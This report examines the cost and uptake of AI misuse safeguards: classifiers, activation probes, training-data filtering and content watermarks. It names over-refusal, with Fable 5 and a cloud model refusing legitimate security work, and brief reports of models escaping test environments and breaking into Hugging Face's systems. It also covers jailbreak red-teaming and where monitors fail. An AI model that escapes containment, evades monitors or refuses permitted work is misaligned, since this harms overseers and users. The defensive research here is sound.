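Misuse classifiers are filters meant to stop people from getting a model's help with serious harm, such as making chemical weapons. A developer that serves its own model can decide on a filter for all its users at once, whereas the makers of open guard models have to persuade other companies to install them. But the developer pays for the extra computing on every answer, and it may lose customers whose harmless requests it refuses. The likely victims of misuse are third parties, so running a classifier wins the developer few customers, and it has good reason to want a cheap one.

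### Anthropic's first classifiers

Anthropic has published the costs of several versions of one such system. It starts from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). The one for chemical weapons lists explaining high-school chemistry as permitted and acquiring restricted chemicals as forbidden. A language model writes example questions and answers for each topic, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. The researchers found that listing permitted topics was essential to keeping wrongful refusals low.

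One classifier checks the user's message and another checks the model's answer. The second classifier rechecks the answer after every token (a word or part of a word), so the user can read the answer as the model writes it, and the classifier can stop the answer partway.

Anthropic designed the prototype to be hard to get past. It invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a subject, and offered them up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions at even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused substantially more requests than later versions did.

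The improved version ran on a smaller model. In an automated test, Claude refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed for each answer and raised the refusal rate on Anthropic's chat service by 0.38 percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues considered the drawbacks small enough to deploy the system. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, another Anthropic paper, that the same drawbacks had limited the system's viability.

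### What made the checks cheaper

Cunningham and colleagues compared the old design with three newer ones. In the table, "serious weakness" means a method that drew harmful answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| System | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Share of real requests refused | Serious weaknesses per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system: separate checks of message and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
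| One classifier that reads message and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one for suspicious exchanges | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier for suspicious exchanges | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Reading the message and answer together made the check stronger but more expensive to run, because a larger model had to read every answer. The researchers then put a smaller classifier in front of it, which sent only about 10% of exchanges to the larger model. As in Claude Code's auto mode, the first check could flag exchanges on weak evidence, because a false alarm led to another check instead of a refusal.

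This design cut costs by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single classifier, but much of the saving came from ordinary engineering. Replacing the larger classifier with an updated and better optimised one would alone have cut costs by a factor of three. The small classifier accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost because it was itself a language model and had to read everything.

The final version replaced the small classifier with a probe, which reuses work that the main model has already done. As a model reads and writes, it turns each token into long lists of numbers, called activations, which it uses to choose the next token. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned from examples and adds up the results:

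*z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

Here the *x*s are activations, the *w*s are weights and *b* is a constant. The higher *z* is, the more harmful the exchange looks. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, whereas a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

The probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier, and the system combines their scores:

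final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose a student asks how to store a laboratory solvent. The probe gives a score of 2, which is high enough to trigger the classifier, and the classifier gives −4. The final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7. If the system refuses only when the final score is above zero, the student gets an answer and never learns that the probe flagged the question.

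Two changes in training made the probe less prone to false alarms. The researchers averaged its score over 16 tokens, so that one alarming word would not trigger it. Their training examples also had labels only for whole conversations, which would normally teach a probe to treat the innocent opening of a harmful conversation as partly suspicious. They therefore gave more weight in training to the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, which also heavily penalised confident false alarms.

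The final system needs 3.5% as much compute as the old one. If the old one added 23.7% to the cost of an answer, the new one adds about 0.8%, which nearly eliminates this part of the alignment tax.

Refusals fell much less. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison they fell by about a third, from 0.073% of requests with the old system to 0.05% with the final design, and both intermediate designs refused fewer requests than the final one. The paper also contrasts its 0.05% with the 0.38% in the earlier paper, which would be a fall of nearly 90%. The probe on its own flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, so a scientist could see more refusals than the average suggests.

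Anthropic measured the 0.05% figure in a "shadow" deployment, running the system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 2025. This let it count refusals before they affected any customer, much as a website operator can test a Content Security Policy in report-only mode before enforcing it.

### Whether the cheaper system is weaker

The cheapest system also had the lowest rate of serious weaknesses, but that rate is based on only one weakness found in about 198,000 test queries. At the old system's rate, testers would have found between three and four on average, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none, so the improvement could be luck. The test conditions also changed between versions, including the protected model and the rewards for testers.

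The cheaper system is stronger, plausibly because its probe and classifier tend to make different mistakes. The probe evaluates the model's internal activity, while the classifier evaluates the text. On about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier tests, the combination let through fewer harmful answers than either did alone.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. Paid testers had not found one for the previous design either, but experts working outside the reward programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A more determined group may therefore succeed even when a reward programme finds no universal jailbreak.

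### Probes in Gemini

Google DeepMind reached a similar design for screening requests that could help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note that checking every request with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost of a service. Their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job. When the researchers sent the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's faster models, the overall error was lower than with either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide.

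A simple probe trained on short requests missed 99% of harmful requests placed in very long documents. Training on long documents solved this but cost 22 times as much. The researchers instead redesigned the probe to pick out the strongest evidence within short stretches of text, which cut the miss rate to 3% without any long training examples.

How a developer values different errors also affects who bears the friction. When choosing a threshold, Kramár and colleagues gave the false positive rate on ordinary requests ten times the weight of the miss rate. They gave the false positive rate on harmless security questions less than half the weight of the miss rate, because they considered occasional mistakes there acceptable. The results for their chosen probe and for Flash were:

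| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Plain harmful requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Disguised harmful requests missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe flagged harmless security questions nearly ten times as often as ordinary coding requests. That is a sensible tradeoff for a company whose customers are mostly not security specialists, but the specialists will be wrongly flagged more often than other customers.

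This research informed the probes that Google now runs in the public versions of Gemini. The rates in the live service may differ from those in the tests. Kramár and colleagues also acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who keep adapting.

### Removing dangerous material before training

A classifier protects a model only while the developer controls the computers the model runs on. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can leave the classifier out, as the programs built around Stable Diffusion did with its safety checker. A few hundred steps of further training can also usually undo safeguards trained into the weights. A developer can avoid both problems by keeping the dangerous material out of the training data.

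In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering training data for biology that could help someone make a weapon. They also filtered in two steps. A keyword search of every document cleared about 92% of them, and a small language model, which takes more computing per document, read the rest. This second step used 0.83% as much computing as training the main model.

The researchers then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and one on all of it. Their strictest filter skipped the second check and removed every document that the keyword search had flagged, which made up 8.4% of the main training set. They tested the models on public biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge without containing it. When the filtered models couldn't compare the possible answers side by side, they did no better than chance.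 The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities from filtering.

The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, over ten times more than earlier safeguards could withstand. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't weaken the protection either, but it quickly undid a rival method applied after training. This is a large advantage with reluctant deployers, because a company can't accidentally restore the missing knowledge when it adapts a downloaded model to its own documents, whereas it could easily remove a safeguard added after training without meaning to.

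Filtering has its own drawbacks. The finding about abilities covers only subjects unrelated to biology, so biologists could still find the model less useful. If the filter removes too much, the developer has to retrain the model rather than change a setting. A filtered model can also use dangerous information it is given, so the protection is weaker for an agent that can search the web.

OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have mentioned filtering harmful material from training data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, no leading developer had given precise details of what it removed or how it checked the result.

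### Moonshot's smaller cut

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published an unusually direct measurement as it prepared to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model had become steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it to do so. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

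On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of tasks and the released model solved 81%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3. The cuts therefore removed 9.5 of the 57.2 percentage points that the new training could have added, or about a sixth. The released model failed twice as many tasks as the version without the cuts, but it is still a far better hacking tool than K3 for anyone who downloads it.

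The effect was probably smaller than in *Deep Ignorance* for two reasons. First, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so it kept what K3 had already learned. Second, hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to preserve, whereas a developer can remove specialist virology knowledge without making a model worse at most other work.

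The cuts seem to have done Moonshot little harm. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Moonshot hasn't published a coding score for the version without the cuts, so the exact loss is unknown, but the released model can still compete for customers who want a coding agent.

Moonshot's stated reason was that it did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). It also had outside reasons for caution, since K3 had drawn scrutiny in August after escaping a test environment, and China had proposed export controls on AI tools for writing malware and finding software flaws a week before the announcement. Moonshot did not cut cyber capability further, partly because it argues that open models help defenders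 check old software that nobody else reviews.

Moonshot's standard is relative to what other models can do, which helps explain why a modest cut was enough. By its own count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. The cuts moved K3.1 Pro from above that score to below it. But a criminal who wants the model that is better at hacking can download DeepSeek's instead, so the cuts prevent less harm than a fall of 9.5 points might suggest.

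### Users who leave

Security professionals object that strict safeguards drive away the people who defend computer systems. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, called this problem the "safety penalty". If a model refuses to explain a piece of malware, an analyst has to do the work by hand while the attack continues. Attackers avoid this penalty because they can choose an open model with few restrictions.

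Cisco Talos's main example is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, but the model refused. Switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, delayed the company's response. Cisco Talos argues that most organisations couldn't have switched so quickly, and advises them to measure how often their models refuse and to consider keeping a less restricted one in reserve. It also suggests a program that automatically sends every refused request to the reserve model.

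Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 drew similar complaints when it launched in June. It shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to a small group of defenders with some safeguards lifted. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passes certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and copying AI models to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that its conservatively tuned safeguards would catch some harmless requests, but said they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% in the earlier paper because a session can contain many requests.

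Individual users' experiences can also differ greatly from the average. cnBeta's *网络安全研究人员质疑Anthropic Fable安全护栏过于严格* (2026) reports complaints from researchers that Fable 5 rejected anything even slightly related to security, including a request for help reading a blog post. Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, said it ended the conversation with a notice that its safeguards had flagged the message as about cybersecurity or biology. Matt Suiche, a security specialist, said asking for secure code was enough to trigger the safeguards. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On the programming test ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

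These accounts show that specialists do encounter friction, but they don't show how many leave because of it. Cisco Talos gives no refusal rates and describes only one company that switched, and that switch was temporary. When harmless users leave, the developer loses income, which may push it to loosen the safeguard for everyone. Their departure doesn't directly reduce the safeguard's coverage, since they pose little risk.

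A misuse classifier catches less misuse when malicious users switch to models without one. Cisco Talos says that state-sponsored groups banned from leading companies' models moved their work to models they run themselves. The classifier still protects the public if these open models are much less capable, because the attackers are left with a worse tool. As the gap in capability narrows, the classifier prevents less harm but annoys just as many legitimate users.

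### Trusted access and narrower filters

Developers have tried to give specialists more freedom without removing the safeguards for everyone. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets approved security professionals use Claude with fewer restrictions, and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is similar. These schemes help the people whose work the safeguards hinder most, but applying takes work, and a company under attack can't wait for approval. Small organisations are probably the least likely to have applied in advance.

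Filtered training data could support such a scheme too. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company serving a filtered model could connect it, for trusted users only, to a database of the material removed from its training data. The model's ability to use information it is given is a weakness in an open release, but it would be useful here.

Passing a flagged request to a weaker model also makes a false positive less of a problem for the user, who still gets an answer. The weaker model may be good enough for ordinary questions but no help with difficult malware, which is why security specialists still complained.

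The other reply is to make the filters more precise. Anthropic has worked to narrow Fable 5's biology classifiers, which now pass flagged requests to the more capable Opus 5. Anthropic describes the work as slow because it has to reduce false alarms without letting more harmful requests through. Suiche expected this kind of refinement and thought it better to start too strict and loosen later.

But Anthropic was willing to accept much more friction once a government had intervened. It withdrew Fable 5 for a time and brought it back in July with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks over 99% of uses of a jailbreak technique that had prompted American export controls. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which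 is ordinary work for many paying customers.

### Which developers use misuse classifiers

Anthropic runs classifiers on Fable 5, and Google runs probes in Gemini. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also checks in two stages: a fast classifier identifies exchanges about a sensitive subject such as biology, and a second one that uses more compute examines those.

Moonshot had no comparable protection on Kimi K3. The British and American government institutes that test AI models evaluated it in July 2026, and The Decoder reports that its safeguards didn't block requests for help with offensive hacking. A probe takes very little computing, so Moonshot could run one on its own service. But anyone could avoid the probe by downloading the weights, so Moonshot would get much less protection from it than Anthropic and Google get from theirs.

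## Watermarks and provenance labels: cheap protection that mainly benefits others

A misuse classifier can be cheap to run and still annoy customers by refusing harmless requests. Marking AI-generated content avoids this problem, because a company with an image generator can hide a mark in every picture without refusing requests or visibly changing the picture. Most of the benefit goes to people who might otherwise mistake the picture for a photograph. Marking therefore tests whether low friction is enough to get companies to adopt a protection that mainly helps outsiders.

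### Two kinds of mark

A watermark is a pattern hidden in the content itself. Google's SynthID makes small changes to an image's pixels that people can't see but a detector can identify. For video, it changes the pixels of every frame, according to Google DeepMind (2024).

Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains a version of SynthID for text. A language model writes one word at a time, and often two or more words would do equally well, such as "shut" and "closed". Normally a random number determines the choice, but with a watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine it instead. The result looks just as random to a reader, but anyone with the key can work out which words it would have produced and count how many match the text.

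Suppose, to simplify, that a passage contains 100 choices between two equally good words. A watermarked passage matches the key all 100 times, while a person's own writing matches about 50 times. If editing scrambles 40 of the choices, about 80 still match, which is far too many to be chance. A passage with only five choices is harder to judge, because one in 32 unmarked passages would match all five. The watermark is also weaker in code and factual statements, where often only one word is right.

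The second kind of mark is a signed note attached to the file. An industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), publishes the main standard for these notes, which users see as "Content Credentials". A note can record which AI system or camera made the file and which software edited it. The company that writes the note adds a cryptographic signature, so a viewer can tell if anyone has altered the note.

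The signature on a provenance label doesn't stop anyone from removing the whole label. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, screenshots, resizing and file format changes as ways the label can be lost. A watermark survives more of these changes but carries less information, so OpenAI now puts both on its images.

### What marking costs the company

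Watermarking text has almost no technical downside. Anthropic reports that it has a negligible effect on speed and adds no tokens, so answers cost the same to produce. It also found no loss of quality in its own tests. Google had earlier given some Gemini users watermarked answers and found no significant difference in ratings. Some critics objected that steering a model's choice of words must make its writing worse. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, a professor who helped lead the drafting of the EU's code on marking answered that quality suffers only in texts shorter than about 150 words.

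The commercial cost may be much higher. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI dropped a plan to watermark ChatGPT's text in 2024, after almost 30% of users in a company survey said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark. People often say they will leave a product and then stay, so the real loss might have been far smaller. But some customers want to present a chatbot's writing as their own, and a watermark makes the product worse for them. Better engineering can't solve this problem, because the purpose of the watermark is to make the text detectable.

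Companies get some benefit from marking AI-generated content. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) points out that training AI models on AI-generated material makes them worse, so a developer can use marks to keep such material out of its training data. A company that also runs a social network or search engine can use marks to limit synthetic content there. A start-up with an image app and no model of its own gets neither benefit.

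### Which image generators add marks

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 popular image generators before any of them had a legal duty in the EU to mark images. They searched Google for "AI image generation" and found ten companies that offered free tools based on their own models. The same search in Google and Apple's App Store turned up 30 more systems, 15 from each, most of which used other companies' models. The last ten were popular models and small apps hosted on Hugging Face.

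The researchers made at least two images with each system, one of a PhD student and one deliberate fake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then read each system's documentation, examined any public code and ran the images through the detectors they could find. A machine-readable mark is one that software can detect, whether or not a person can see it.

| Type of system | Number tested | Machine-readable mark | Visible label |
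|---|---|---|---|
| Companies using their own model | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Companies using another developer's model and saying so | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Models and apps on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Apps that don't say whose model they use | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| All | 50 | 19 (38%) | 9 (18%) |

The 38% figure for machine-readable marks is generous because five of the 19 systems marked only some of their images. The other 14 (28%) marked theirs consistently. Twelve of the 19 used a note in the file, which is easy to remove, and eight used a watermark (Google's Gemini used both). But the figure could also be too low, because the researchers could have missed watermarks that have no public detector, and their way of downloading images from some systems may have removed a note.

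Eight of the ten companies with their own models added marks, compared with 11 of the other 40 systems. This may be because marking is easier for a company that builds a model, since it can put the mark in once for everybody. An equally plausible explanation is that these companies benefit from the marks themselves, since many also run platforms or need clean training data. They also tend to be larger and better funded, and the study can't separate these explanations.

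Some smaller companies may have added a watermark without knowing it. The documentation for six of the eight watermarked systems didn't mention the watermark. The researchers found these marks with the detector for an open-source watermarking library that Stability AI and Black Forest Labs use in their popular image models. But many other systems built on these developers' models had no detectable watermark. Stable Diffusion's safety checker similarly reached only the users whose software kept it.

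Visible labels are the best evidence that friction alone doesn't explain low adoption. Putting a small logo in the corner of every image takes hardly any work, yet only nine systems did it, and only four (8%) used a logo that users couldn't remove. Rijsbosch and colleagues attribute the low figure to the effect on users' experience, not to expense or technical difficulty. Three of the nine systems removed the label for paying customers, so these companies evidently expected people to spend money to avoid it.

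### What platforms do with the marks

Most people see AI images and videos on social media, where the platform decides whether to read a mark and whether to tell users about it. In October 2025 Indicator, an online publication that investigates deceptive content, published an audit of Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. Indicator made 516 posts of AI images and videos over three weeks, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools, while TikTok labelled videos made with its own tool but no others.

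The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a smaller test from the same month. Reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, checked that it had Content Credentials and posted it on eight platforms, all of which removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was "altered or synthetic", in a description that viewers had to open. The test used only one video, and Meta and Pinterest had promised to label only images. However, TikTok and LinkedIn had promised to use Content Credentials for video as well.

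Indicator repeated its audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest now labelled 67% of the test posts, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%, and was the only platform that hadn't improved since October. Labelling improved partly because Google's generators had begun adding C2PA notes more consistently.

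Some marks failed even though both companies had done some of the work. Meta's AI tool labelled images as synthetic using an older type of metadata, defined by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry. IPTC reports that Instagram recognised some of these images but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, apparently because they don't check that part of the file. Meta did not seem to be adding C2PA metadata, although it sits on the steering committee of the group behind it.

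Platforms also have a reason to read a mark without showing it. Andy Parsons, who works on C2PA at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read provenance notes but sometimes use them only internally. The platform then benefits from knowing which uploads are synthetic. Showing users a label might reduce engagement. Uuk cites a Cambridge researcher who points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it. Platforms also have ordinary engineering reasons for failing to show labels, and the audits don't show which reasons mattered more.

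### Why one company's mark achieves little

An employer that turns on multi-factor authentication protects its own accounts whatever other employers do, but a watermark or provenance label on an image protects an ordinary viewer only if the generator adds it, it survives editing and uploading, and the platform shows it.

Suppose generators mark 80% of AI images, 80% of the marks survive editing and uploading, and platforms display half of the surviving marks. Viewers then see a label on 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 32% of AI images. If generators mark every image, the share rises only to 40%. If platforms instead display every surviving mark, it doubles to 64%. If platforms display none, ordinary viewers don't benefit from the marks, although a journalist with the original file can still check its mark.

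Each company therefore has less reason to act while the others don't, as with the secure internet protocols that Anderson and Moore described.

Watermarks make viewers less dependent on platforms, because the mark can survive an upload that removes the note attached to the file. Google has built its SynthID detector into its search engine, so a person can check an image without the platform's help. But someone has to suspect the image first, and a detector recognises only the marks it was made for. Anthropic's key can identify text from Claude but not from another company's model. OpenAI's checking tool covered only OpenAI's content when it launched in May 2026. A negative result from either doesn't show that a person made the content.

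This problem would shrink if more companies used the same system. it-daily's *Explosive Growth in AI Token Processing* reports that Google had put SynthID marks on more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026. Google could do this because it decides for all its users at once. Google (2026) acknowledged that the system works at scale only if more companies mark their content, and announced that OpenAI, Kakao and ElevenLabs would join Nvidia in adopting it.

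Even if every well-known generator marked its output, much of the risk could remain. Someone planning to deceive people can choose a tool that adds no marks, or run an open model at home and remove them. Marks are likely to work better against images that confuse people by accident, or that people repost without knowing their origin.

### Marking becomes a legal duty

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies that offer generative AI systems to mark the systems' output in a machine-readable way. The marks must be effective, robust and compatible with other systems as far as technically feasible. Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes, meaning realistic fakes of people, places or events, must also disclose that the content is artificial.

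The marking duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

On 10 June, the EU published the final version of a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to comply. According to the European Commission's *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice* (2026), signatories will have a simpler relationship with regulators, who will focus on whether they follow the code. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. By 18 November, the list kept by the European Commission (2026) had 266, including 103 in the section on marking.

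The number of signatures is a poor measure of uptake. Of the ten companies with their own models in the 2025 study, only Google and OpenAI were on the November list. But Adobe and Midjourney, which hadn't signed, were already marking images in 2025, and companies that don't sign still have to obey the law.

The EU duty falls on whoever offers the finished product, even if the model behind it is open-source. That includes the small app makers who were least likely to mark their images in 2025. Rijsbosch and colleagues would prefer developers to build robust watermarks into their models, so that an app's images would be marked unless its maker removed the watermark. Model developers can also sign the code, and Black Forest Labs has done so.

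California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026, after the state postponed it from January. It covers images, video and audio but not text. At first it applied only to generators with more than a million monthly users, whose providers had to add a hidden mark, provide a free detector and let users add a visible label. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that an amendment, SB 1000, removed the size threshold on 30 September, with immediate effect. The amendment kept the requirement for a hidden mark but dropped the one for a visible label option, which customers were most likely to notice.

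SB 1000 also addresses marks that are lost after a developer licenses its model to another company. If the developer knows that a licensee has changed the system so that it no longer complies, the developer has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. A notified licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. The developer doesn't have to look for violations, so it may never learn of many of them.

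From 1 January 2027, California will also require large platforms to detect certain kinds of provenance data, tell users when it is available and let them inspect it, according to LexBlog. Sites that host AI models for download will have new duties from the same date, and camera makers will follow in 2028, TechInformed reports. These duties address the weakness the audits found, since AI developers have more reason to add good marks if platforms have to show them.

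### What companies have changed so far

The clearest change is in text. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed this kind of watermark in 2022, and Google DeepMind published its method in 2024, so the technology was available well before the EU's AI Act applied. Anthropic announced its own text watermark on 14 August 2026, citing compliance with the Act. It is applying the watermark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a reliable way to limit it to the EU. OpenAI announced in October that it was extending its marks to text, also to comply with the Act, but only in the EU.

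The low technical burden of watermarking text was not enough to persuade either company. A mandate also reduces the business a company loses by watermarking, because customers who dislike the watermark can't avoid it by switching to another provider that obeys the law. With images, by contrast, OpenAI began adding Content Credentials in 2024, and most of the model makers in the 2025 study were marking them before they had to. They may have acted partly because they expected the law.

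No published study has yet measured how much the duties increased marking. The closest evidence is a test of detectors that Indicator and WITNESS, a human rights organisation, published on 12 August 2026. It covered 13 companies with enough traffic to meet California's original threshold. Indicator found no dedicated public detector at seven of them, and only one of the other six detectors recognised every image from its own company's tool. Some companies publicly committed to watermarking only after the laws took effect.

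That test took place within days of the deadline, and it measured whether people could check for marks more than whether companies added them. Checking may lag behind marking for some time. PPC Land reports that the EU code requires detectors to work with one another by 2 February 2027. Rijsbosch and colleagues have published their testing software, so another team could repeat the 2025 study on the same systems. A rise above 38% would show that more generators add marks. Measuring how often viewers see a label would take another audit of the platforms, preferably after California's duties begin in January.

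## How to weigh adoptability against strength

A researcher who releases a mitigation usually can't rely on a law to make companies use it, and so may have to choose between a strong version that few deployers will accept and a weaker one that most will. *We are not Future-ready* (2025) reports this conflict in interviews with AI developers in Europe about 19 ways of protecting privacy. The developers widely accepted the simpler methods but often thought the advanced ones too expensive, too slow or too damaging to the product. Similarly, developers of AI agents said in *The Perils of Agency* (2026) that making an agent safer often meant limiting its autonomy or its use of tools, which were the reasons for building an agent.

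### The basic calculation

The share of total harm that a mitigation prevents is its strength multiplied by its coverage:

harm prevented = strength × coverage

A mitigation with 90% strength and 10% coverage prevents 9% of harm, while one with 50% strength and 80% coverage prevents 40%.

The weaker mitigation does better if its advantage in coverage is larger than its disadvantage in strength. In this example the strong mitigation is 90 ÷ 50 = 1.8 times as strong as the weak one, so the weak one has to cover more than 1.8 times as much risk to do better. If the strong one would cover 10% of the risk, the weak one has to cover more than 18%. If the strong one would cover 56%, the weak one can't match it even with full coverage. A researcher who can't predict either coverage figure may be able to judge whether the ratio between them is above 1.8.

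The rule comes from public health, where a treatment that works well in a trial does little for a population if few people take it. NCCMT's *Assessing the public health impact of health promotion initiatives* (2010), a guide from a Canadian public health centre, traces it to Abrams and colleagues, who in 1996 defined a programme's impact as its reach (the share of the population that receives it) multiplied by its efficacy. *Evaluating the public health impact of health promotion interventions* (1999) proposed the RE-AIM framework, which adds three factors: how many clinics or workplaces adopt the programme, how faithfully they deliver it, and how long it lasts. The Canadian guide multiplies all five, so a programme that scores 80% on each has an impact of 33%. For a content filter, the extra factors would be how many companies install it, whether they set it to block anything, and whether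 it is still running a year later.

Glasgow, Klesges and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluating the impact of health promotion programs*, show how much the extra factors can matter. In their invented example, a health department must choose between two programmes for smokers. A telephone service reaches 80% of smokers with an effect size of 0.20, and an intensive group course reaches 25% with an effect size of 0.65. Multiplying reach by effect size gives about 0.16 for each.

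Glasgow and colleagues then subtract penalties for unrepresentative participants, side effects and uneven results. The telephone service loses most of its score because it works better for women and richer smokers, which leaves it at 0.03, below the course's 0.078. But far more organisations could run the telephone service well. They score it 0.22 on this, against 0.04 for the course. Multiplying the two scores for each option gives the telephone service a total about twice that of the course.

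Glasgow and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove that multiplying the scores is better than adding or averaging them. Multiplying has a firmer basis for AI mitigations when strength and coverage are both measured as shares of harm. If a filter stops half the harm at deployers who account for 80% of all harm, it stops 40% of the total. But this holds only if the harm doesn't move elsewhere and the filter works as well in use as it did in tests.

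### When the adopters pose little risk

Surveys usually measure uptake, the share of deployers that adopt a mechanism. A researcher who uses uptake in place of coverage can get the wrong answer, because the people who volunteer for a programme are often not those who most need it. *RE-AIM Planning and Evaluation Framework* (Glasgow, Harden and colleagues, 2019) cites a workplace wellness programme that employees were more likely to join if they had higher incomes, more education and a better understanding of health information.

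Careful companies may likewise be the first to install a filter. If 80% of deployers run the weak mitigation but account for only 15% of the risk, it prevents 7.5% of harm, less than the strong mitigation prevents when it covers 10% of the risk. But the strong mitigation probably has the same problem, since only very careful deployers will accept it. If the share of risk covered is half the share of deployers for both mitigations, each prevents half as much harm and the weak one still prevents more.

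### When misusers move or adapt

Accidents happen wherever a system is running, but someone who wants to misuse a model can look for one without protection. If *m* is the share of blocked misuse that succeeds somewhere else, the calculation becomes:

harm prevented = strength × coverage × (1 − *m*)

If half of the blocked misuse succeeds elsewhere, the weak mitigation prevents 20% of harm instead of 40%. The strong one may lose an even larger share of its effect, because with 10% coverage almost everyone it blocks can find another system, so *m* could be close to 1. As coverage rises, blocked users have fewer alternatives and each additional deployer matters more. But one capable model that anyone can download without safeguards could keep *m* high even if every other deployer runs the mitigation.

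Strength is also usually measured per attempt, but a persistent attacker needs only one success. If attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 1 − 0.5¹⁰ = 99.9% chance of getting through at least once against a filter that blocks 50% of attempts. The chance is 65% against a filter that blocks 90%, and 10% against one that blocks 99%. The 90% filter therefore stops about 35% of these attackers and the 50% filter about 0.1%, so the weaker filter would need roughly 350 times the coverage to stop as many.

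Real attempts aren't independent. Attackers learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to work, but a provider can ban an account after a few suspicious requests. Attackers may also share what they learn. If they publish a way around the weak mitigation after two months, its average strength over two years is about 4%, and at 80% coverage it prevents only 3% of harm.

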